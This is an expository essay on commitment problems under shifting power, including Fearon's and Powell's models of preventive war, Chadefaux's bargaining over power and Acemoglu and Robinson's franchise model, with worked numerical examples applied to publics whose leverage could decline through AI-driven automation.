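# Commitment problems under shifting power, and why declining publics seldom act first

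## Bargaining when either side can resort to force

A commitment problem arises when two parties would both prefer a deal to open conflict, but the deal fails because one of them will later have reason to break it and nothing can stop it from doing so. Shifting power makes the problem worse. A party that expects to grow stronger (the rising party) can promise restraint, but both sides know it will be able to demand more once it is stronger. The party that expects to grow weaker (the declining party) must choose between accepting a promise it cannot rely on and using its strength while it still has some.

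Political scientists developed the idea of commitment problems to explain wars, and economists later used much the same reasoning to explain why ruling elites gave ordinary people the vote. It applies wherever a population is losing power over its rulers, as might happen if AI replaced much human work.

### What fighting costs, and what that leaves to bargain over

Fighting destroys things, so the two sides together have less to divide after a war than before it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, describes a pie that shrinks once the fighting starts, which means that some division of the original pie would usually have given each side more than it ends up with. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that any account of war between rational opponents must therefore explain what kept them from a settlement both would have preferred, and not only show that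 war looked attractive to somebody.

In a simple example, sides A and B dispute a prize worth 1, which could be a territory or a country's income for a year. If they fight, A has a 0.6 chance of taking the whole prize and B a 0.4 chance. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. On average, fighting is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. The total is 0.8, which is less than the prize because the fight uses up 0.2.

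A will refuse any settlement that gives it less than 0.5. B will refuse any that leaves it less than 0.3, so A can have at most 0.7. Both sides therefore prefer any share for A in the bargaining range, between 0.5 and 0.7, to fighting. The width of this range, 0.2, is the bargaining surplus, which is what remains to divide after each side gets what it could secure by fighting. In general, if A wins with probability p and the costs of fighting are c_A and c_B, the range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B and the surplus is c_A + c_B, so the range exists as long as fighting is costly.

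*National Security Strategy* (Slantchev 2014) sets out for students some less obvious results of this reasoning. Suppose war is worth 0.5 of the prize to A and 0.3 to B, and A currently holds 0.8. B has only 0.2 and would rather fight. A prefers any share above 0.5 to war, so it gives up some of what it holds and the peace lasts. The two sides can never both prefer war to the existing division, because A's share would have to be below 0.5 and B's below 0.3, and the shares add up to 1. Even a side that is certain to lose may keep something. If A is sure to win, fighting is worth 0.9 to A, so B may still keep up to 0.1. B's leverage then comes entirely from what A would lose in beating it. By the same reasoning, a public with no hope of unseating its rulers can still bargain if they would lose a lot by putting it down.

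The arithmetic gives a range, and where the two sides settle within it depends on things the example leaves out, such as who makes the final offer.

Fearon's result depends on three assumptions. There is one true probability of victory, even if the sides estimate it differently. Neither side likes gambling for its own sake, though Fearon allows that Hitler may have been an exception. And the two sides can divide the prize as finely as they like. This last assumption looks the weakest, since two princes cannot share one throne. Fearon replies that governments can nearly always add money or other issues to a deal, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France, and that Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is a commitment problem. Two sides could avoid the losses of a war by drawing lots for a throne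 at the same odds the war would give them, but they have no way to hold the loser to the result.

### Why bargains fail anyway

That leaves two standard explanations for rational opponents who end up fighting.

Private information is one reason bargaining can fail. Suppose A thinks its chance of winning is 0.8, while B puts A's chance at 0.4. A holds out for at least 0.7 and B will concede at most 0.5, so no division satisfies both. They could share what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and each knows this about the other. Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Japan's leaders knew much better than Russia's how well the Japanese army would fight. They could not just announce it, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe them, and explaining how they planned to win might have made the plan useless.

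The other explanation is the inability to commit, which can lead to war even when the two sides agree about everything. Suppose A and B settle on 0.6 for A, and both know that A's chance of victory will rise from 0.6 to 0.85 next year. Next year's bargaining range will run from 0.75 to 0.95, so A will prefer fighting to keeping the 0.6 it agreed to. B will then have to give up more, and it knows this when it signs. Neither side has lied or miscalculated. Fearon stresses that the distrust comes from the situation and would arise even if each side understood the other's motives perfectly. He and Powell also worked out how large and fast a shift in power must be to make fighting rational for the declining side.

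Private information has probably received more attention than commitment problems in the formal study of war, but Powell gives a reason to doubt that it is a complete explanation. After a few years of fighting, opponents generally know each other's strength, so a war caused only by private information should end. Yet of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. Commitment problems may have kept these wars going, though the length of the wars does not prove it.

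*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that explaining why a particular war broke out comes close to explaining why a tossed coin landed heads. If so, models of this kind can help identify what makes conflict more likely, but they will be worse at explaining any single war or revolt.

The commitment problem is the one that matters for declining publics. Rulers and ruled may well agree about which way power is shifting, but their agreement would not solve the problem.

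### Terms

*Preventive action* is costly action a party takes now because its position will be worse later. *Pre-emptive action* is a response to an attack the party thinks is about to come. A union acts preventively if it strikes this spring because new machines will make its members easier to replace by autumn. It acts pre-emptively if it walks out tonight because it expects the employer to lock the gates tomorrow morning. Levy, in *Preventive War*, sums up the preventive motive as "better now than later" and distinguishes the two by what the actor wants. The pre-emptor would rather have no war but sees no choice, while the preventer wants a war soon to avoid the risk of a worse one later. One of Levy's examples of prevention is Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor. For pre-emption, Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both prefer to live in peace but each fear a shot in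 the back, because no sheriff can hold the other to a truce.

*Discounting* means giving less weight to a benefit the later it comes. The *discount factor* is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the fraction of a benefit's value that remains when it comes one period later. Someone with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 values $100 next year at $90 today, and $100 in two years at $81. A payment of $100 every year forever, starting today, is worth 100/(1 − 0.9) = $1,000 to them, but only $200 to someone with a factor of 0.5. A party that discounts heavily has less reason to give something up now to protect against losses years away.

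To *lock in* a future benefit is to secure it so that it does not depend on the other side's later goodwill. A tenant can lock in the rent with a five-year lease at a fixed price, but not by accepting the landlord's assurance that it will stay low. A benefit that is not locked in is a *revocable concession*, which the giver can withdraw once the pressure that produced it has gone, such as a bread subsidy that a government announces during riots and cancels once they end.

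*De jure power* comes from rules and institutions. *De facto power* is the ability to harm or obstruct others through force, strikes, revolt or non-cooperation, whatever the law says. In a small factory, the owners have the votes, but the only engineer who can keep the machines running may get her way by threatening to quit. *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2005) illustrates the difference with Chile. Salvador Allende gained a great deal of de jure power by winning the presidency, but in 1973 the army used its de facto power to overthrow him. In 1980 the army's leader, General Pinochet, rewrote the constitution. Acemoglu and his co-authors argue that he did this, even though the army already held power by force, because de facto power is usually temporary. The coup had depended on an economic crisis and American encouragement, and the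 army could not expect such conditions to return whenever it needed them, so Pinochet tried to lock in its position while he could.

### From states to publics

The same framework fits a public and its rulers. "Fighting" becomes revolt, a general strike or mass non-cooperation, such as refusing to pay taxes. The probability p becomes the chance that the rulers outlast it. The costs are lost wages, injuries and prison for the public, and lost production and revenue for the rulers. If the rulers are side A and the earlier numbers apply, the public could expect 0.3 from an uprising, so it should be able to get between 0.3 and 0.5 without one.

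The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024), which explains the prize-winning work of Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, contains a simple model of such bargaining. A revolution in the model always succeeds but destroys a fixed fraction of the economy's assets. If that fraction is 30 percent and the public would otherwise revolt, a bargain that both sides could trust would save the 30 percent, which is the surplus they have to divide.

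A lease can lock in terms for a tenant and landlord because a court can enforce it. As Acemoglu and colleagues point out, no third party enforces the decisions of a state, so a public that wants lasting protection has to change who holds power or who owns what. It can demand a constitution that limits rulers, as the English Parliament did after 1688, when it took control of taxation. It can demand the vote, which Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise*, treat as a commitment to future redistribution that a one-time payment cannot provide. Or it can demand an ownership stake, such as shares in a national fund that pay a dividend every year without a new government decision. Rulers can still suspend constitutions, ignore elections and seize property, but the hope is that they would lose more by doing so than by cancelling a subsidy.

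The main difficulty in applying Fearon's model of states to a public is that it treats each side as a single decision-maker. That is already a simplification for states, and a public is millions of people. Each of them may prefer to stay home and let others take the risk, since a successful revolt or strike benefits everyone whether or not they joined it. Economists call this the collective action problem. Because of it, a public's chance of winning and the damage it can do depend on how many people each participant expects to turn out, and these expectations can change within days. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that there is no satisfactory theory of when groups overcome the problem. Any estimate of a public's strength is therefore much less reliable than an estimate of an army's.

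### Using the threat without the fight

A declining party can use its strength without fighting. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the economist Schelling wrote that brute force works when someone uses it, "whereas the power to hurt is most successful when held in reserve." In another passage, quoted on the website Athenarium, he compares the threat of violence between states to the threat of a strike in industrial relations. A union that wins a contract because the employer fears a strike loses no wages.

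A party in decline might engage in costly struggle, which is preventive action proper, or in *preventive bargaining*, which means using its leverage before it fades to obtain protections meant to outlast it. A union that expects new machines in autumn could strike in spring, or it could use the possibility of a spring strike to get severance pay and retraining into a binding contract. Evidence that declining parties rarely start fights does not by itself show that they rarely bargain.

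A threat works only if the other side believes it. If a public could expect a share of 0.3 from an uprising and its rulers leave it 0.2, its threat to rise is believable, and the rulers do better to concede at least another 0.1. If it already has 0.4, it would lose by rising over its present share, and the rulers know that. The danger for such a public is that its share will shrink over the next ten or twenty years. Whether its threat is believable then depends on whether people would bear costs now for protection later, and so on how heavily they discount the future and how well they can act together.

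Why can't a rising party credibly promise restraint, even when it would gain from being believed? And why does a declining party that can foresee its decline so seldom use its remaining power to secure protection?

Many declining parties do not act early, which is puzzling if promises of restraint are worth little. Levy points out that Britain did not go to war to stop the rise of the United States at the end of the nineteenth century, and that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union or China to keep them from getting nuclear weapons. There may be good reasons for waiting. A declining state can look for allies or build up its own strength, and war now is also risky; Levy quotes Bismarck's remark that preventive war is "like suicide for fear of death." Other reasons have less to do with prudence. Levy notes that a leader who fights today bears the political consequences personally,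 while the consequences of waiting may fall on a successor.

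## Models of states: why a rising party's promise fails

### Fearon's model of preventive war

In Fearon's model of preventive war, A and B divide a prize worth 1 every year, forever, instead of once as in the earlier example. Each year A announces the share x that it will take, and B either accepts the rest or goes to war. The winner of a war gets the whole prize in that year and every later one, and each side loses a one-time amount, c_A or c_B, by fighting. A is the rising party, whose chance of winning a war is p₁ in the first year and a higher p₂ in every later year. Both sides know these numbers and have the same discount factor, δ.

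A prize of 1 every year is worth 1/(1 − δ), so a war in the first year is worth (1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c_B to B. We can find out whether B would start one by working backwards from the second year.

By the second year A has finished growing, and it will demand as much as B will put up with. B can accept a share of 1 − x₂ every year, worth (1 − x₂)/(1 − δ), or it can fight for (1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c_B. A's best demand makes these two amounts equal:

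x₂ = p₂ + c_B(1 − δ)

B then gets exactly what a war would have given it, and A keeps the whole bargaining surplus.

In the first year A is still fairly weak and would like to buy B off. The most it can do at once is to take nothing and leave B the entire prize for that year. It would also like to promise B more than 1 − x₂ in later years, but when those years come it will have no reason to keep the promise. The best B can expect from waiting is therefore 1 + δ(1 − x₂)/(1 − δ), and B attacks if

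(1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c_B > 1 + δ(1 − x₂)/(1 − δ)

Putting in the value of x₂ and multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives Fearon's condition:

δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²

The left side is roughly the growth in A's chance of winning. The right side depends on what a war costs B, and for a patient B it is very small. With a discount factor of 0.95, the stream of prizes is worth 20. Suppose a war would cost B 4, a fifth of the stream's value, and A's chance of winning today is 0.4. The right side is then 0.01, and B attacks if A's chance next year will exceed about 0.43.

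The large loss from fighting now, c_B, does little to deter B because B loses nearly as much by waiting. If B waits, A will exploit B's reluctance to fight and raise its demands by the same amount, starting a year later.

### What the declining party fears

In Fearon's model, the declining state, B, fights in the first year to escape the peace it would have to accept in the second. The rising state, A, would not need to attack in the second year, because B would give way. Preventive war is often explained differently, as the choice of a declining state that expects an attack later and would rather have the war now. Fearon's example is the war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to have a great deal of bargaining power over a country that depended on oil. A declining public may likewise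 have no reason to expect violence from its rulers, only lower pay and fewer rights, on terms just good enough that revolt is not worthwhile.

Fearon also uses the Kuwait case to show that the distrust doesn't depend on hidden motives. Whatever Saddam Hussein intended, less competition among oil sellers would have raised prices. So B gains little from learning that A means well if A would still charge as much as buyers will pay.

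Motives can also change. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could assure rival states that it would not use a large lead in AI to threaten their survival. They discuss the problem that officials who make a promise may leave office or become more aggressive once domination is within reach. This makes promises even harder to believe, but Fearon's result holds even if motives stay the same.

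The problem arises from B's inability to commit as well as A's. If B could bind itself to fight in the second year rather than accept worse terms, its bargaining position would not collapse, and it would have less reason to fight in the first year. But once the second year arrives, B does no better by fighting than by accepting, and A knows this. Similarly, a union might announce in spring that it will strike in autumn over any pay cut. If new machines can do most of the work by autumn, the members will probably decide that a strike is no longer worthwhile, and the employer can predict this.

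### When the shift is larger than the surplus

Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, found that bargaining breaks down in models of coups, civil wars and party politics in the same way as in Fearon's. In all of them, two parties divide a stream of benefits and cannot commit to how they will divide it later. Each can use some kind of power to secure a share, but using it destroys part of the total. The share each could secure also changes over time.

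Let V be the value of the whole stream, and let M_A(t) and M_B(t) be what A and B can each be sure of getting from time t onward, whatever the other does. Game theorists call this a party's minmax payoff. In these examples it is the value of fighting. To keep the peace, A must offer B at least M_B(t). A can hand over this year's prize, worth 1. From next year on, A will not settle for less than M_A(t+1), since it could get that much by fighting. The most it can credibly promise B out of the future is whatever is left, V − M_A(t+1), discounted by a year. Bargaining therefore fails if

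M_B(t) > 1 + δ[V − M_A(t+1)]

This year's prize and the discounted stream from next year on make up the whole stream, so 1 + δV = V. Using this, and subtracting M_A(t) from both sides, gives Powell's inefficiency condition:

δM_A(t+1) − M_A(t) > V − [M_A(t) + M_B(t)]

The left side is the growth in A's power over one period, measured by what A could get by fighting. The right side is the bargaining surplus. Bargaining is certain to fail when this growth exceeds the surplus, because what B can claim today and what A will be able to claim tomorrow then add up to more than there is to divide.

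Powell (2006) applies this to a version of Fearon's model in which B, the declining party, makes the offers and fighting destroys a fraction of every year's prize. Suppose that fraction is 0.2, the discount factor is 0.95, and A's chance of winning is 0.4 now and 0.7 from next year on.

If B fights now, it has a 0.6 chance of getting 80 percent of a stream worth 20, so fighting now is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 20 = 9.60.

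If B waits, it gets at most the whole prize, 1, in the first year. From the second year, A could expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of each prize by fighting, so B must leave it that much and can keep 0.44. Keeping 0.44 every year from then on is worth 0.95 × 0.44 × 20 = 8.36 today. Waiting is therefore worth at most 9.36, and B fights, even though the war will destroy a fifth of each prize.

Powell's condition gives the same answer. Fighting is worth 6.40 to A today. Next year it will be worth 11.20, or 10.64 after discounting, so A's power grows by 4.24. The surplus is 20 − 6.40 − 9.60 = 4.00, which is too small to cover that growth. If A's chance of winning rises only to 0.6, its power grows by 2.72, which the surplus can cover. B can then get up to 10.88 by waiting, compared with 9.60 by fighting, so it has no reason to fight.

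In the first case, B's two options differ by only 0.24. A would pay that much to avoid the war and will have plenty of income to do so, but it cannot hand the money over soon enough. Powell notes in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* that loans or foreign aid would help because they raise what the rising side can pay immediately. He adds that fighting is more likely in hard times, when there is less to hand over.

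B's patience matters too. With a discount factor of 0.5, the war would be worth only 0.96 to B. A could then prevent it by offering B the first year's prize alone, however strong A was going to become.

### First strikes and dangerous concessions

Powell (2006) shows that two other causes of war work the same way. One is the advantage of attacking first, as with the gunslingers who cannot trust each other. Suppose each side has a 0.65 chance of winning if it attacks first and 0.35 if the other does, and that fighting destroys 0.2 of the prize, as before. Attacking first is then worth 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 of the prize. No division can give both sides 0.52, so at least one will always prefer to attack. Even if neither side's long-term strength changes, power shifts while they bargain, because a side that makes an offer gives the other a chance to strike first. If the other side does, the chance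 of winning for the side that made the offer falls from 0.65 to 0.35.

Fearon doubts that this often causes war by itself. Even in July 1914, when European leaders seem to have had extreme beliefs about the value of attacking first, they did not reason this way. He thinks first-strike advantages more likely narrow the bargaining range, which makes other problems harder to solve.

The other case is a concession that makes the side receiving it stronger. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finnish government refused, largely because it believed he would use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Peace talks within a country can raise the same difficulty, because a rebel army that trades its weapons for seats in parliament gives up its means of holding the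 government to the deal.

A concession of this kind is dangerous if it changes the odds suddenly, as the loss of a mountain pass might. Fearon showed in a later model that the two sides can avoid war when each small concession changes the odds only slightly.

For very patient parties, Powell's results give the same threshold in all three cases, d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction of the prize that fighting destroys. If d is 0.2, the threshold is 0.25. Preventive war is certain if the rising party's chance of winning increases by more than the threshold in one step. War is also certain if attacking, rather than waiting to be attacked, changes a side's chance of winning by more than the threshold. A concession can make war certain only if it changes the chance of winning by at least the threshold. The threshold is higher when fighting is more destructive, so peace remains possible under larger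 shifts in power.

### Who makes the offers

In Fearon's model the rising party makes the offers, while in Powell's 2006 version the declining party does. The difference matters because, as Powell shows in a related model, a rising party that makes every offer can hold the declining party to what it would get by fighting. The declining party then gets none of the surplus from avoiding war in later years, and the rising party can credibly add only today's prize.

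If A makes the offers in the worked example instead of B, A leaves B only 0.24 of each prize in the second year, because that is what war is then worth to B (0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24). B could keep 0.44 when it made the offers. The most B can now get by waiting is 1 + 0.95 × 0.24 × 20 = 5.56, far below the 9.60 it gets by fighting. B now fights even if A's chance of winning rises only to 0.6.

| A's chance of winning from next year | B fights now | B waits and makes the offers | B waits and A makes the offers |
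|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (no change) | 9.60 | 13.92 | 10.12 |
| 0.43 | 9.60 | 13.46 | 9.66 |
| 0.60 | 9.60 | 10.88 | 7.08 |
| 0.70 | 9.60 | 9.36 | 5.56 |

The last two columns give the most that B could get by waiting. B will tolerate a one-step increase in A's chance of winning of about 0.28 if B makes the offers, but only about 0.03 if A does. The two columns always differ by 3.80, which is the value of the surplus that goes to whichever side makes the offers (0.2 a year, starting next year).

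If a shift in power is large enough to meet Powell's inefficiency condition, conflict is unavoidable whichever party makes the offers. A smaller shift can still lead to conflict if the rising party makes them.

A public facing a ruler is usually in this weaker position. Governments set taxes and make laws, and people then comply or resist. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model of the franchise, as Powell describes it, the rich set the tax rate while they are in power, and the poor then accept it or revolt.

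With these numbers, a public with a 0.6 chance of winning would revolt if it expected even a very small decline, which is hard to reconcile with how rarely publics revolt. But most publics probably have a much lower chance of winning. A public with a 0.2 chance would have to expect that chance to fall by more than a quarter in one step before revolt was worthwhile. If the chance is below one in sixteen, a revolt is worth less than a single year's prize, and the rulers can always offer the public enough to prevent one. A very weak public might therefore not revolt because it has so little power left to lose.

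The example also suggests that a right to make proposals is valuable in itself. A parliament that controls taxation, or a union that can open wage talks, may be able to propose terms and make the other side respond. In the example, this right is worth 3.80 out of a total of 20, but only if it lasts. The last column of the table covers a public that can make the offers today but expects to lose that ability next year.

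A binding threat by B to fight later would help in much the same way. Suppose A's chance of winning will rise to 0.6 and A makes the offers. If B could bind itself to fight unless it got 0.52 of each prize, A would do no better by fighting and could be expected to give in, so B would have no reason to fight now. If A's chance will rise to 0.7, even a binding threat is not quite enough. B would need about 0.45 of each prize to make waiting worthwhile, and A would rather fight than leave B more than 0.44.

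### How large real shifts are

Powell doubts that shifts in power are often large enough to meet his condition. In the 2004 article he reports his earlier suggestion that differences in economic growth change military power too slowly to cause war in this way, though he admits it is very hard to choose realistic numbers for such simple models. In the later paper he adds that a party expecting to weaken can often offset some of the loss by spending more on arms.

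Changes in outside support might shift power faster. The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin closely studied 30 civil wars, chosen at random from the 139 that had begun since 1945. They found that changes in foreign support for one side were associated with the war's ending, and that most of these changes did not seem to result from events in the war. This suggests that sudden shifts occur and matter, although the evidence is about how wars end rather than how they begin.

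Powell considers the statistical evidence strongest for American state politics, where a few seats can change which party controls a legislature. In Rui de Figueiredo's model, a party that holds power but expects to be out of it most of the time makes its policies hard to reverse, even if they work less well as a result. He found that when fiscal conservatives were politically weak, they were more likely to propose giving the governor a line-item veto, the power to strike out single items of spending. In another study, he and Richard Vanden Bergh found that Democrats were more likely to impose procedural rules on state agencies when they thought their control was temporary.

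These declining parties used their power while they had it, without anything like a war. But they could rely on courts and constitutions to preserve what they had done, and Powell warns that the findings have limited relevance where institutions are weak.

Fearon's and Powell's models of preventive war also take the shift in power as given. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro object that the declining side may be able to prevent the shift. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, summarises their reasoning. If a state's new power will come from visible military investments that take time to add to its strength, the threat of war will deter it from making them. Preventive war then requires some uncertainty about whether a shift is under way, as with a nuclear programme that a government describes as peaceful. The argument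 covers power that a party chooses to build, and has less force when power shifts as a side effect of something else, such as population growth or trade.

### Giving up the sources of power

Fearon suggests that a rising party unable to make its promises believable might instead give up some of its future strength, and he interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. When one state gained territory, other states expected it to let them make similar gains, which reduced their reasons to attack it.

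*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) turns the suggestion into a model. Two sides bargain over both a territory and the resources that determine who would win a war in the next period. If they can divide those resources freely, war never happens, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been. The rising side gives up the resources that would have made it stronger, so it doesn't have to promise not to use that strength.

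In the worked example where A makes the offers, A would have to give up nearly all of its growth, limiting its future chance of winning to about 0.43. It would still do better than by going to war today, getting about 10.40 instead of an expected 6.40.

One of Chadefaux's historical examples is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The United States was building a fleet that would have overtaken Britain's, and under the treaty it scrapped both unfinished ships and ships already afloat. Another is the policy of the Duke of Choiseul, an eighteenth-century French minister who kept the French navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. It is hard to know how much these measures did to keep the peace, since war might not have broken out without them.

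Chadefaux also describes conditions under which the solution fails. Some sources of strength, such as military experience or knowledge, are hard to hand over. Others can't be divided into small amounts, as a state has either no nuclear weapon or at least one. The same thing may also provide both power and benefits. China might reassure its neighbours by slowing its economic growth, but it would give up income as well as power. When power and benefits overlap, war can occur if the rising side cares less about the future than the declining side does, because the rising side will then be unwilling to make large sacrifices now.

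Patell and Guest make a similar distinction for AI, between commitments that penalize a government for breaking its word, such as a public pledge that would be embarrassing to break, and "foreclosure guarantees", which make the feared action very difficult or impossible. A penalty has to outweigh what the government could gain by breaking its word *after* it has become much stronger, and a sum that looks enormous today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer. The mechanisms they think might work best are also the most speculative, partly because some depend on technology that does not yet exist. They are more hopeful about cases in which rivals are unsure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage or would want to use it against them, since partial reassurance might then be enough to prevent a war.

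Chadefaux counts representative parliaments and the extension of the vote as ways for rulers to give up some of their future power within a country.

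## Models of rulers and citizens: why a vote is worth more than a promise

Acemoglu and Robinson built their 2000 model to explain why several European elites extended the vote, even though this meant giving up control of future taxes, which they would presumably rather have kept. The citizens' power in this model comes and goes, whereas the rising party in Fearon's and Powell's models grows stronger and stays stronger. The elite's promises are hard to believe because the citizens may be weak again when the elite is due to keep them.

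### A threat that comes and goes

A rich elite governs a country where the poor are more than half the population. In a threatened year, an event such as a slump or a lost war makes it possible for the citizens to overthrow the government. In any other year, a revolution would destroy everything worth taking, so nobody attempts one. Each year has probability q of being threatened, regardless of what happened the year before.

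At the start of each year, both sides learn whether it is a threatened year. The elite then either extends the vote or keeps power and sets a tax, whose proceeds everyone shares equally. The citizens see the elite's choice and decide whether to revolt. If they have the vote and do not revolt, the majority sets the tax.

A revolution in a threatened year always succeeds. It destroys part of the country's capital, the citizens keep the rest forever, and the elite loses everything, so the elite will concede whatever it must to prevent one. But it can pay only so much in a single year, because above a certain tax rate people would produce at home instead, where the government cannot tax them. Like the rising party in Powell's model, the elite may be rich enough to buy peace but unable to pay soon enough.

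In a year when the citizens cannot revolt, the elite pays nothing. It may have promised to continue the transfers, but the citizens can no longer punish it for stopping. Acemoglu and Robinson look first at equilibria in which each side responds only to present conditions, not to past promises (game theorists call these Markov perfect). In these equilibria, citizens who accept a transfer can expect another one only when they are able to revolt again.

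Once the citizens have the vote, the majority rather than the elite sets the tax every year, including years when there is no threat of revolt. The citizens have used de facto power that will soon fade to obtain de jure power that lasts. The de jure power lasts in the model because Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the elite cannot take the vote back.

The model also assumes away the collective action problem. In it, citizens who stay home during a revolution get none of the proceeds, so everyone has a reason to join. It leaves out the possibility that each citizen stays home because they expect the others to.

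### What a promise is worth

The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that revolting would give each citizen 3 more than they would have if they never received any transfers. The elite can pay at most 0.5 a year, and the discount factor is 0.95. If the elite pays in threatened years only, its promise is worth

0.5 × (1 + 19q)

The 1 is this year's payment, which the citizens are sure to get. A payment of 1 in every later year would be worth 19 today, but they expect to be paid in only a fraction q of those years.

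If the elite faces a threat of revolt in one year out of ten, its promise is worth 1.45 to the citizens, and they would rather revolt. The promise is worth 3 only when q, the chance of a threat in any given year, reaches about 0.26, or roughly one year in four. A vote that secures 0.5 every year is worth 10 whatever q is. The elite would prefer to pay only occasionally, so it has no reason to extend the vote if transfers are enough to prevent a revolt.

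Surprisingly, a public that can rarely threaten its rulers can win the vote before a better-organised one, because it has to get something permanent when it has the power to do so. A public that can make such threats every few years can rely on being paid each time.

Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party in the late nineteenth century, got a welfare state, while Britain and France extended the vote. The comparison fits the model but is weak evidence for it, because Germany and Britain differed in how much influence a vote carried as well as in who could vote. German men over 25 could vote after 1870, but landlords controlled voting in the countryside and parliament could not appoint ministers.

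Scholars also dispute the British case. Acemoglu and Robinson quote Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1832 Reform Act, as wanting "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that they misread Grey's statements and made some errors in presenting the evidence. Lizzeri and Persico, in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage*, accept that a latent threat of violence helped bring about reform in Britain, but question whether it was serious enough to persuade the elite by itself. Statistical studies have since tested the link between unrest and reform in many more countries.

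### The last window

A public that is losing its power for good is the extreme case. If it can revolt this year but never again, q is zero, and the promise of transfers is worth only this year's 0.5. The citizens would rather revolt, and the elite can prevent a revolt only by giving them something that will last.

This assumes that both sides know the window is the last one. Citizens who wrongly believe that threats will return in three years out of ten would value the promise at 3.35 and accept it. The elite would have good reason to encourage this mistake. A declining public could therefore settle for revocable concessions, even if it were patient and well organised, because it judged its future strength by its past strength.

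### The correction

In the original paper, the elite always extends the vote in a threatened year if q is below the threshold, 0.26 in the illustration. Acemoglu and Robinson later published a correction, and Acemoglu's lecture slides, *Institutional Change and Democratization* (2019), contain the corrected result.

Citizens who expect to get the vote soon may be willing to wait for it. Suppose q is 0.1 and everyone expects the elite to extend the vote whenever it is threatened. The elite could then offer a transfer of 0.5 this year instead of the vote. Citizens who accept get 0.5 now and expect a vote worth 10 at the next threat, which is worth about 6.55 today, allowing for the likely delay. The total is 7.05, far more than the 3 they would gain by revolting, so they accept. The elite can therefore refuse the vote without provoking a revolt, so it will not always extend the vote when threatened.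 But if it never did, the citizens would revolt.

In the only equilibrium in this middle range, both sides act partly at random. The elite extends the vote with some probability and otherwise offers transfers, and the citizens sometimes respond to transfers by revolting. Revolutions can then happen even though both sides would have been better off if the elite had extended the vote.

| Chance that a year is threatened (q) | Value of transfers in threatened years only | Value of a transfer now and the vote at the next threat | Chance that the elite extends the vote when threatened |
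|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.60 | 2.10 | certain |
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 5.37 | 0.30 |
| 0.10 | 1.45 | 7.05 | 0.12 |
| 0.20 | 2.40 | 8.42 | 0.02 |
| 0.30 | 3.35 | 9.01 | none |

With these numbers, the elite is certain to extend the vote only if q is below about 0.0175, or about one threat every 57 years. The correction therefore matters a lot for publics that threaten their rulers every ten or twenty years. It does not affect the last window, because citizens with no later opportunity gain nothing by waiting.

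The same reasoning suggests that a public should sometimes wait, even when it sees its decline coming. Suppose both sides know that the citizens will be able to revolt every year for ten years and then never again. In the tenth year the elite must extend the vote. In the ninth, the citizens can look forward to a vote worth 10 next year, or 9.5 today, so they will not revolt even if they get nothing that year. The same holds in every earlier year, so they are right to wait. But they have to know which year is the last, because if their power runs out a year sooner than they think, they are left with nothing.

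### Partial reform and remembered promises

Acemoglu and Robinson's model treats the vote as all or nothing. A reform that leaves the poor a minority of voters does not commit the elite to anything, and one that makes the poor the majority is equivalent to full democracy. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2020), a comment on Acemoglu and Robinson's correction, treats democratization as a matter of degree.

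Suppose that, in the illustration, the elite can give the citizens a limited say, such as seats in a chamber with some control of the budget, so that the citizens get their way in a fraction of quiet years. If q is 0.1, a say in about 18 percent of quiet years, together with the transfers in threatened ones, is worth exactly 3 to them. The elite don't need to offer more than this, now or at the next threat. Citizens who turn the offer down therefore can't expect a full vote later, so they have no reason to wait, and the random behaviour disappears. Rarer threats still bring larger reforms. When q is zero, the citizens need a say in about 26 percent of later years.

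The elite gives up less under partial reform than under full democracy, so it is more likely to respond to a last threat with partial reform. But partial reform leaves the elite in charge most of the time, with more opportunities to undo the reform.

The result also depends on the assumption that citizens ignore broken promises. In an appendix to the 2000 paper, Acemoglu and Robinson let citizens remember them. If the elite has failed to pay in quiet years, the citizens can then refuse transfers at the next threat and insist on the vote. This makes some payments in quiet years credible and lowers the value of q at which the elite has to extend the vote. In the illustration, the elite could credibly promise about 0.12 in each quiet year and 0.5 in each threatened one as long as threats came more often than about once in fifty years. But the elite keeps its promise only because it expects another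 threat, so the amount it can credibly promise for quiet years approaches zero as q does.

### Repression

Acemoglu also gives the elite the option of repression. In this version, repression always works but uses up part of everyone's income, and the elite has to repeat it each time a threat returns.

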